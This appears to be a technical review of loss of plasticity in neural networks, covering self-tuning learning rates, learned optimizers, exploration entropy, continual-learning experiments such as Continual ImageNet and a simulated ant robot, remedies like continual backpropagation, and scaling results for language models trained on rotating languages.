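# Learned optimizers and meta-learners that destroy their own future adaptability

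## How a learning system can lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new things, caused by its own earlier training. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. Researchers first described this decline more than two decades ago in networks that had been trained for a long time, and have since found it in image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. It appears most readily when the learning problem is non-stationary, meaning its data, rewards or goals change during training.

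Some systems also adjust part of their own learning process, such as the size of their updates, how often they try something unfamiliar, or the whole rule by which they update. Such a system could in principle tune itself until it stops learning. This is lock-in if the system's tuning does not restart its learning and a sensible fixed setting would have kept it learning. How often this happens, if it happens at all, is an empirical question. Networks that lose their ability to learn as they train, self-tuning step sizes and shrinking exploration have been studied in separate literatures, and a result in one does not automatically apply to the others.

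### Gradient steps and the two loops

Training proceeds in small steps. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a weight is 2 and the slope of the loss there is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight to 1.7. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step moves it to 1.9997, and the network will need thousands of steps before its behavior changes much. With a learning rate of zero, the network does not change, however wrong its outputs become.

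An engineer usually picks the learning rate, but in a self-tuning system a second training process does. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a system's parameters, which are its weights, from its meta-parameters, which are settings of the learning process such as the learning rate. The inner loop trains the weights, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-parameters, generally on a slower timescale.

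The outer loop needs some signal to follow, and one common choice is the meta-gradient, the gradient of later performance with respect to a meta-parameter. Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a product of two factors: how the updated weights would shift if the setting changed, and how the later loss would shift if those weights changed. For a learning rate and an outer loop that looks one step ahead, the product is simple:

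meta-gradient = −(inner gradient before the step) · (outer gradient after the step)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the meta-gradient is negative and the outer loop raises the learning rate. If they conflict, it lowers the rate. If the inner gradient is zero, the meta-gradient is also zero, so the outer loop gets no signal for adjusting the rate. A higher rate would not help such a network anyway, because multiplying a zero gradient by any rate gives a zero update.

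The horizon is the number of inner-loop steps after which the outer loop evaluates the result. Luketina and colleagues trace the effect of a setting through only the last few updates, because tracing it through all of training takes too much computation and may give a poor estimate while the problem keeps changing. Benefits that arrive after the horizon are not counted, which can cause short-horizon bias, a preference for settings that do well early and badly in the long run.

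A learned optimizer replaces the usual update rule with a learned one. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses as one baseline a three-layer network that receives a few numbers for each weight, such as its current gradient and a running average of past ones. The network outputs a direction *d* and a magnitude *m*, and the weight moves by 0.001 × *d* × e^(0.001*m*). An outer loop trains this small network on many example runs. Engineers then apply the finished rule to new problems, usually without an outer loop to correct it.

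### Exploration and policy entropy

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and it gains evidence only about the actions it tries. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. An agent can explore by choosing at random a small fraction of the time. It can also earn a bonus during training for keeping its policy, the probabilities it gives to the possible actions, from becoming too narrow. In both cases, an outer loop could tune the number that sets how much the agent explores.

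Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible actions. For a language model, these are tokens, the pieces of words it builds text from. With two actions and natural logarithms, an even split gives the maximum entropy, 0.69. A 90 to 10 split gives 0.33, a 99 to 1 split gives 0.06, and complete certainty gives zero. At 99 to 1, the agent tries the rarer action about once in a hundred choices, so if the rewards change and that action becomes the better one, the agent will take a hundred choices, on average, to get its first evidence of this.

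A good policy has low entropy once the agent has mastered a task that stays the same. Low entropy does harm when the agent settles too early or when the task later changes.

### What plasticity is

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new within a fixed amount of further training. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measure it by training the network from its current weights on a sample of new tasks for a set number of steps, then subtracting the average final loss from a fixed baseline. Loss of plasticity is the drop in this measure since the start of the network's original training. If the average final loss on new tasks was 0.1 when the network was new and is 0.4 now, its plasticity has fallen by 0.3, whatever the baseline.

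The definition concerns the functions a network can learn through training, which are fewer than those it could represent. A network with a billion weights can in principle represent a huge range of functions, but gradient descent cannot find any of them if all the network's units have saturated, meaning that their outputs no longer respond to their inputs.

Losing the ability to learn is different from forgetting, which is the loss of what a network had already learned, and either can happen without the other. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network may perform as well as ever on its old tasks while its ability to learn future ones declines. A network can also lose an old skill because it is still learning fast, and new training has overwritten what it learned before.

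Researchers use "loss of plasticity" for two problems. A network may fail to fit new data, so its loss stays high even on the examples it trains on, or it may fit those examples but fail to generalize to others. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, isolated the second problem. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then on the full set. They compared it with a classifier trained on the full set from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but on images held back from training, the continued network reached 51.7% accuracy and the fresh one 56.2%. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but then the continued network took about as long to train as a new one.

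*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that a network unable to make effective updates will also do badly on unseen data, but that a network can do badly on unseen data while still updating freely. In the latter case the network is still learning, so "locked in" does not describe it well.

### Measuring it

One way to measure plasticity is to record how well the network learns each task as it arrives. This takes no extra work, but it works only if the tasks are about equally hard, because a difficult task late in the sequence would otherwise look like a loss of plasticity. Experimenters can keep the difficulty similar by drawing every task from a common pool, as in long sequences of two-class problems taken from the ImageNet photograph collection, or by repeatedly shuffling the labels on the same images.

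The other way is to use a held-out probe task. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* At the end of each round, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. The main model therefore never trained on Vietnamese, and the task was equally new each time.

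Whether a network appears to have lost plasticity also depends on what it is compared with. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss relative to a freshly initialized network trained on the same final task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare each model with its own result after the first round. For language models, the second comparison is probably more sensitive, because a model that already knows eight languages has such a head start over random weights that the first would not show a modest decline.

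Short probes of a network's ability to learn can be unreliable. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, trained copies of small networks for 100 updates on a new task, and first checked whether this probe could detect a deliberate change. They scaled the weights leading into some units up or down and scaled the outgoing weights the opposite way, which leaves the network's outputs identical but alters how it responds to training. The probe failed this check at first, but passed once they used larger changes and a slightly shorter averaging window. A third repeat of the noisiest measurement then brought its reliability up to standard. They found no sign that a network's training history predicted its response to the probe better than its current state did, though with only six test histories they could have detected only a large benefit.

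Testing a self-tuning system also requires choosing which settings the copy should use. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer's stored averages before each task, so any decline they found had to come from the weights. A probe that used a standard learning rate would not detect a problem in a system that had only lowered its own rate to near zero. Running the probe once with standard settings and once with the system's own can separate these causes. If the copy learns only with the standard settings, the system's settings are the problem. If it learns with neither, the problem is probably in the weights.

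### Three ways to stop learning

**The weights degrade under a fixed rule.** The network deteriorates even without an outer loop. Dormant units are a common symptom. Researchers identify them by dividing each unit's average absolute activity by the mean for its layer and counting the units that fall below a small threshold, such as 0.01. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant units cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it.

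Joudaki and colleagues explain why such damage can persist. If a unit has saturated on every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so those weights stop changing. If several units have become exact clones, they receive matching error signals and remain identical. Joudaki and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot leave either state. Small disturbances can free the units. In the simpler networks they studied, a single step with random noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough for cloned units to start drifting apart.

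The damage can also happen suddenly. In 2023 Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorize random labels for handwritten digits, then shuffled the labels and continued training. They used Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer that divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their typical size. After the shuffle the gradients jumped, and the average rose faster than the measure of size, so Adam took oversized steps that saturated most of the network's units. Using different fixed settings for Adam prevented this.

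In networks that normalize their internal signals, the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate, which for Adam is the set rate divided by the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a third with the set rate unchanged. This looks like self-tuning, but it is only a side effect of weight growth. In their experiments, raising the effective rate again improved later learning.

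**The system reduces its own learning or exploration.** An outer loop may do this by lowering a learning rate. In reinforcement learning, a policy may also do it without an outer loop, because the policy determines which actions the agent tries next. Training makes rewarded actions more probable, so the agent tries the alternatives less often and gathers less and less evidence in their favor. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the entropy of a language-model search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a language model trained to reason, states that once entropy is close to zero, further training data hardly changes what a model produces.

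**A learned rule can fail outside the conditions it was trained for.** A learned optimizer may work well for the first few thousand steps and then stall or diverge. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how the optimizer is trained. Each training run normally starts from random weights, so the optimizer is trained mostly on early steps. Its small errors then accumulate and push the network into states that were rare in training. *Celo2* (2026) reports a learned optimizer that avoided this failure and successfully trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its own training runs.

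### Two tests for lock-in

The control test is whether the same system would have kept learning with the setting held fixed. The choice of fixed value matters. Cho and colleagues tuned two coefficients that set how closely a policy sticks to recorded behavior, and averaged 83.0 across fifteen benchmark tasks. When they retrained with both coefficients frozen at their final tuned values, the average was 78.4, so the tuning clearly helped. But final values would be the wrong control for a suspected lock-in, because a system that had driven its learning rate to zero would be compared with a copy whose learning rate was fixed at zero. The starting value is a fairer control, and so is the best value from a search over fixed settings, which Luketina and colleagues used.

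The recovery test measures whether the system's own tuning restores learning after the task changes. In one of Luketina and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a small grid world collected one of two objects, one good and one bad, which swapped roles every 100,000 steps. An outer loop tuned the agent's exploration bonus. When the outer loop had information about recent rewards, it raised the bonus sharply after each swap. Without that information, the bonus stayed almost flat and the agent recovered more slowly.

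The outer loop without reward information does poorly on the recovery test, but its agent earned a total reward of 1.32, compared with 1.24 for the best fixed bonus and 1.74 for the better-informed version. No fixed setting would have done better, so this is weak tuning rather than lock-in. A network with frozen units could also fail the recovery test for reasons unrelated to its settings, but then the control would fail too. A tuned system is locked in only if it stays stuck while the control keeps learning.

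With a learned optimizer, the setting being tested is the entire update rule, so the control is a hand-designed rule such as Adam on the same task. Starting the hand-designed rule from the weights where the learned optimizer stalled shows whether the network can still learn from those weights.

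## Networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, one of the most thorough demonstrations of plasticity loss, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks with standard methods, without self-tuning, for far longer than researchers usually do. The networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks. A self-tuning learner built on such a network is subject to the same decline, and an experimenter who overlooks this may blame the tuning for damage that also happens under fixed settings.

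### Two thousand pairs of classes

The main test, Continual ImageNet, uses photographs from 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each task is to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses in one task and stop signs from school buses in the next. A thousand classes yield about half a million pairs, so the sequence can run for thousands of tasks without getting harder. On each task the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the experimenters then measured its accuracy on 200 images it had not seen. The network started with random weights and kept its weights from one task to the next, except for those into its two output units, which the experimenters set to zero at every change of task.

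*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that a deep network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden units and only adds up weighted pixel values. Guessing would score 50%, so the deep network lost almost a third of its advantage over chance. The *Nature* version gives an early peak of 88% and no figure for the end of the sequence, but it describes the same fall to around the linear network's level or below.

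The learning rate affected when the decline began, but no rate prevented it. A rate of 0.01 worked best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With lower rates, accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was only slightly above the linear network's. At 0.1, training broke down after a few tasks. This matters for the control test for lock-in because a system that tuned its own learning rate and did badly on these tasks would have done no worse than the fixed rates, so its decline would come from the weights.

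Dohare and colleagues found similar declines in other experiments. In one, an 18-layer network learned to distinguish five classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, then received five more classes at a time until it had all 100. It continued to train on the old classes, so forgetting was not a factor. Because the problem grew harder with each addition, they compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continued network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. They reset its learning rate to 0.1 at the start of every stage, so a decaying rate schedule cannot explain the loss.

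A test that took less computation used handwritten digits. For each of 800 tasks, the experimenters rearranged the pixels of all 60,000 images in a new way and showed the network each image once. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some within 150 tasks. Giving the network a million examples before each change did not prevent the decline.

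### A robot that forgets how to walk and cannot relearn

A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, so its learning problem can change even when its environment does not. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to move forward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Better settings for its optimizer, Adam, made the failure less severe but did not prevent it.

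Dohare and colleagues then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. They point out that this combines forgetting with loss of plasticity, because the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not relearn one. Experiments of this kind typically stop at about 3 million steps, before the collapse would be visible.

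Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn by estimating the value of each action. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained these agents on a repeating cycle of Atari video games and found that the agents also lost the ability to learn good policies. As training went on, fewer of the network's units were active and the gradients shrank.

### What changes inside the network

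The learning rule and the difficulty of the task are the same on the 2,000th task as on the first, and only the weights differ. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for useful properties that small random weights have and that training gradually destroys, and tracked three of them on the rearranged digits.

The networks used ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A unit whose input is negative for every example always outputs zero, so it is saturated, or "dead", and stops learning. At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Dead units in the first layer, which receives non-negative pixel values, never recovered.

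The weights also grew. Large weights tend to make the loss surface steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so training with a learning rate low enough to be stable in the steep directions is very slow in the flat ones.

Meanwhile, the units in a layer became more redundant. The effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer produces. To calculate it, one takes the strength of each pattern as a share of the total and finds the entropy *H* of those shares, just as for a policy:

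effective rank = e^H

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A low rank does no harm on the current task, which may need only a few patterns. But the network starts each new task from its solution to the previous one, and the new task may need patterns that the network no longer produces.

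These three changes do not explain every loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also tried dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. Networks trained with dropout had about as many dead units as the others, and similar weights and rank, but they lost more plasticity.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues found further exceptions in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023). They trained small networks on 1,280 images of digits, shuffled the labels repeatedly, and varied only the type of unit. Networks with ReLU units lost plasticity. So did networks with leaky ReLU units, which let a small part of a negative input through, even though their updates grew larger. Networks with tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1, kept their plasticity on this problem even though their rank fell. Adding a penalty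 that kept the rank of the leaky networks high did not stop them from losing plasticity.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a different cause, the loss of directions in which the loss surface curves. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and its effective rank indicates how many such directions there are. They estimate this rank from the gradients of individual examples. A direction at right angles to all these gradients counts as flat, and a small step along it barely changes the error on any example. In all of their benchmarks, plasticity fell when the number of curved directions at the start of a new task fell. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports a clear link between this rank and accuracy on rearranged digits and Continual ImageNet. The link is weaker on growing sets of CIFAR classes, where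 the tasks also get harder, which confounds the comparison.

Researchers have not settled on one cause of plasticity loss. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) argues that the various symptoms all arise because gradient descent can still change the network's outputs easily in some directions but hardly at all in others. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown.

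### Out-of-date averages in Adam

The optimizer can also do damage. Adam's default settings can cause it to take oversized steps after a sudden change of task. Adam divides a running average of gradients by a measure of their typical size, the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the second keeps 99.9%, so the second adjusts far more slowly.

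If a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square are both 1, and Adam moves the weight by exactly the learning rate at each step. If the task then changes and the gradient jumps to 100, the first average is about 65 ten steps later and the second is about 100. The square root of the second is 10, so Adam's steps are about 6.5 times their normal size. Dohare and colleagues prevented this in the robot experiments by making both averages keep 99% of their old value at each step. The square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares, so with equal settings no step can be larger than the learning rate.

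This made PPO's updates much smaller and more stable, but the robot's network still lost plasticity, so out-of-date averages were only part of the problem. On the rearranged digits, with Adam at its default settings, about 60% of the units died and the network lost almost all its plasticity.

### Steps that shrink as the weights grow

Weight growth also lowers the effective learning rate in networks with normalization layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, work out by how much. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient. It also means that a step of a given size turns the weights through only about half the angle, and in these networks only the direction of the weights matters. For plain gradient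 descent the two effects multiply:

effective learning rate = learning rate ÷ (weight norm)²

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The effective learning rate is inversely proportional to the square of this norm, so doubling the norm cuts the rate to a quarter. With Adam, the effective rate is inversely proportional to the norm itself, because Adam cancels out the size of the gradient.

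Plain gradient descent always lengthens the weights of a normalized network. Scaling up the weights does not change the output, so the gradient has no component in that direction and every step is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, such a step makes them longer. Unless something limits this growth, the network's effective learning rate therefore falls for as long as it trains.

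Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, repeating this 500 times with new labels. In a network with normalization, the weights grew, the outputs became less sensitive to changes in the weights, and performance on later tasks fell. Without normalization, the weights also grew and performance also fell, but the sensitivity rose to unstable levels. When they shrank the normalized network's weights back to their original length after every task, keeping their direction, the network continued to perform as well as a new one.

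That comparison closely resembles the control test for lock-in. The normalized network slows its own learning and does not recover, but it would have kept learning if its effective learning rate had stayed steady. This is still not lock-in, because no part of the system adjusts the rate.

A falling effective learning rate can also be useful. Lyle and colleagues found that an agent learning a single game can learn some parts of the task only at a low effective rate, and that weight decay can hurt by keeping the rate too high. The decline becomes a problem when the rate gets very low while the agent still has new tasks to learn.

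In 2025, Lyle and colleagues tested whether raising the learning rate again, which they call re-warming, would restore learning. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 and then on the full set, much as Ash and Adams had done. When they held the weights at a constant length and raised the rate for the second stage, all three reached the same final accuracy. Raising the rate without controlling the weights worked less well, because the longer weights canceled part of the increase. A version that monitored the loss for sudden changes and raised the rate when it detected one also closed the accuracy gap.

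In a separate experiment, a small language-model-style network learned to add numbers modulo 117. It trained for several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate so low that it only memorized its examples. Raising the rate to 0.001 was not enough to change this, but at 0.01 the network learned the general rule, so the long period of very small steps had not permanently damaged it.

Repeatedly raising and lowering the rate improved scores in several Atari games but made training unstable in others, such as *Seaquest*. Stopping after ten cycles and then keeping the rate low gave more consistent gains.

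### Continual backpropagation and other remedies

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy replaces a few little-used units with new ones as training proceeds. They call it continual backpropagation, after the standard method for calculating gradients. Each update works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Update each hidden unit's utility, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer: new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.
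3. Count the units in each layer that are older than a set age, multiply by a small replacement rate, and add the result to that layer's running total.
4. When the total passes 1, replace the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtract 1 from the total. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so adding it does not disturb what the network already does. The zero weights also give the unit a utility of zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it again. With a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

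Dohare and colleagues compared this with two existing methods and with a complete reset to random weights. The first method, weight decay (L2 regularization), pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The second, Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb, does the same and adds a little random noise to every weight.

| Method | Continual ImageNet | Rearranged digits | Growing CIFAR-100 | Simulated ant |
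|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Still improving after 5,000 tasks | Reduced the loss | Already in the standard system, which lost plasticity | Mostly prevented decline, but limited performance |
| Shrink-and-perturb | Performed well | Almost no loss | Reduced the loss | Little better than weight decay |
| Continual backpropagation | Best result | No loss | No loss | Best result, combined with slight weight decay |
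| Complete reset | Slightly lower accuracy and much slower | Stays at the level of the first task | Standard of comparison | Loses everything learned |

Continual backpropagation's advantage over a complete reset is mostly speed. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, whereas a new network needed about 125. A reset also erases everything the network has learned. That is acceptable if the system has stored its past data and can retrain on them, but PPO keeps very little of its past data.

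All of these remedies need tuning. On Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average accuracy over the full 5,000 tasks, which an engineer could not do without knowing the future tasks. Weight decay and shrink-and-perturb helped only within a narrow range of settings and made results worse outside it. Continual backpropagation was less sensitive to its settings on the digits, but with PPO its results depended heavily on the replacement rate. It also does nothing to prevent forgetting, since it measures a unit's usefulness only on current data.

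### Is gradient descent enough?

Dohare and colleagues conclude that "methods based on gradient descent are not enough" and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their own ImageNet results count against the stronger form of this claim. A network trained with weight decay, which adds no randomness, was still improving after 5,000 tasks. In the random-label experiment by Lyle and colleagues, shrinking the weights after each task, which is also not random, was sufficient.

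Changing the units can also help. Abbas and colleagues largely restored learning in their Atari agents with concatenated ReLUs, which pass on both the positive and the negative part of each input, so that some signal always gets through. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* compares eleven types of unit on CIFAR-100. When the networks trained on all classes together, ReLU reached 72.1% accuracy and a leaky version with a randomly varying slope reached 73.7%. When the classes arrived in groups, ReLU reached 24.4%, the random-slope version 33.0%, and a leaky version with a fixed slope 28.6%, although these figures reflect forgetting as well as plasticity.

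In the same study, the best fixed slopes for negative inputs were between about 0.6 and 0.9. When each unit learned its own slope, the slopes drifted down to between 0.3 and 0.6, and accuracy was 30.1%. These learned slopes worked less well than a good fixed slope, but the units continued to learn, so this is poor tuning rather than lock-in.

There is also evidence that randomness helps. On the rearranged digits, weight decay stopped the weights from growing, but units kept dying and the rank kept falling. Weight decay also did not protect the network that received CIFAR-100 classes in stages. In the robot experiments, only strong weight decay prevented a decline, and it kept the weights so small that the robot never settled on a good way of walking. On another simulated robot, a two-legged walker, performance fell somewhat even with weight decay. Adding continual backpropagation solved the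 problem in each case.

Randomness is most clearly useful for repair. Joudaki and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot free a fully saturated unit or separate exact clones, but noise or fresh weights can. However, Lyle and colleagues showed in 2024 that a normalization layer just before the ReLU lets a small gradient reach a dead unit, because normalization ties each unit's input to those of its neighbors. Adam can then enlarge that gradient enough to revive the unit.

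In these experiments, standard networks trained by unmodified gradient descent often lost plasticity over long sequences of tasks. Keeping the weights small or choosing different units can sometimes prevent this without randomness, but adding randomness has worked across more of the problems tested. Plasticity loss also seems to require nonlinear units, since *FIRE* (2026) notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, a deep network with purely linear units learned every new set of shuffled labels.

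### Predicting the loss from inside the network

Engineers could step in early if they had a reliable sign that a network was losing plasticity. Falling rank and dead units are two candidates, but Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn a particular task.

A network can have a high-rank representation and still be unable to learn a new task. Suppose its hidden units respond in distinct ways to 98 of 100 inputs and not at all to the other two, so the rank of its representation is 98 out of a possible 100. The new task is to output 1 for one of those two inputs, −1 for the other, and 0 for the remaining 98. If the output weights start at zero, the outputs for the 98 are already correct and produce no error. The other two inputs do produce errors, but no hidden unit responds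 to them, so the gradient is zero and the network makes no progress at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would, with high probability, remove almost all of the error in one well-chosen step.

Wang and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately stylized, and real networks will rarely match them exactly. However, setting the output weights to zero before every task is less artificial than it looks, because Continual ImageNet does this too.

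They then tested how well different measures predict learning. They saved networks at many points during training, measured how much each one reduced its error on a new task, and checked how often each measure correctly predicted which of two networks would learn more. Guessing would be right half the time, and both rank measures did better. For a single step of training on rearranged digits, the effective rank was right for 85.8% of pairs and the Hessian rank for 82.1%. On a simple regression problem, the figures were 69.8% and 73.4%. The share of active units was right for only 34.6% of pairs on the digits, so networks with more active units usually learned less.

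The paper's own measure, optimization readiness, was right for 90.6% of pairs on the digits and 98.7% on the regression problem. It is the squared size of the gradient relative to the current loss, multiplied by the share of the gradient that is signal rather than noise from the choice of examples. Calculating it requires labeled examples of the new task, so it can show whether a network is ready for a task engineers already have, but not whether the network could learn one that nobody has thought of yet.

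### Sudden and gradual change

Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) asked how much of the loss of plasticity comes from these sudden switches. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with random labels. When the labels changed suddenly, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

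They then made the change between tasks gradual. The old labels faded until every digit was equally likely, and then the new labels faded in. With 50 small steps between one task and the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, with a slight loss after task 35. With only two steps, the network did better than with none but still declined. Training on the evenly spread labels at the halfway point may itself help, since learning to be uncertain could undo some of the effects of memorizing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a simpler method that gradually replaced old examples with new ones also preserved plasticity, including in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

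Liu and Mou also offer a theoretical explanation. If the network is at the bottom of a bowl in the loss surface and each small change moves the bowl only slightly, gradient descent can follow the bottom as it moves. Their proof assumes that each new loss surface is a slightly transformed copy of the old one, so the bottom of the bowl stays just as low. The proof therefore does not cover a new task whose good solutions lie somewhere else entirely.

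These results suggest that standard tests overstate how quickly a network would lose plasticity when its data change slowly. But slow change can still cause a loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues created a regression problem in which a single input bit flipped at long intervals, and small networks still lost plasticity with each of six common types of unit. Their robot lost the ability to relearn how to walk on a floor that never changed, because its own changing behavior kept altering the data it learned from.

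## Language models trained on repeated cycles of languages

Dohare and colleagues trained small networks, none of them on text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (June 2026) looked for the same decline in Transformer language models and studied how long increasing model size can delay it. Their models had no outer loop, so the study measures plasticity loss under a fixed training rule and cannot show lock-in.

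The eight models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding layers, which hold a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each model learned to predict the next token in 5 billion tokens of English, then in 5 billion tokens each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before returning to English. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

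### Scoring the Vietnamese probe

After each cycle, the experimenters trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured its loss on held-out Vietnamese text at fixed points during training. The score was the area under this loss curve, equivalent to the average loss during the run, so lower is better. A copy that learns more slowly gets a higher (worse) score even if it reaches the same final loss. For example, if two copies start at a loss of 5 and finish at 2.5, but the first passes through 3 and 2.6 and the second through 4 and 3, their average losses are about 3.3 and 3.6.

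The score also depends on how much a model's earlier languages help with Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model scored 2.65 when its only earlier language was English and 2.70 when it was Japanese, a difference of 2%. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that such differences often hid the loss of plasticity, which was relatively small. Always probing after Russian removed the problem.

The experimenters reset the optimizer before each task, so a worse score had to come from the weights. If the weights have only grown in norm, a higher learning rate might restore normal learning.

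### When each model began to decline

In most of the models, Vietnamese at first became easier to learn with each cycle. The 53-million-parameter model improved on its first-cycle score by 0.5% and the largest model by more than 1.5%. Further cycles then made Vietnamese harder to learn.

To find the turning point more precisely, the experimenters added probes after Chinese and German, two languages that help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does. They smoothed each curve and took its lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss.

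| Parameters | Onset (tasks) | Onset (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Onset from the fitted law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 | 46 |
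| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 | 138 |

Even after a model's ability to adapt starts to decline, it may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after its first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model passed its best point at 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its first-cycle score until 320 billion.

The models kept learning Vietnamese, only somewhat more slowly, and none came close to the collapse of Dohare and colleagues' walking robot. Zyphra, the company behind the study, overstates this result in its summary, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, when it warns that a model whose developers simply keep training it on new data is "doomed to grind to a halt".

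### The scaling law

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets, where *T* is the number of tasks before the decline and *P* the number of parameters outside the embedding layers:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so *T* is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *T* is about 5 times as large (7^0.8269), so the model would begin to decline after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

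The exponent is below 1, so the onset grows more slowly than the model does. Doubling the parameters delays it by 77%. Multiplying *T* by 5 billion tokens and dividing by *P* gives the number of tokens per parameter at onset:

tokens per parameter = 65,000 × P^(−0.1731)

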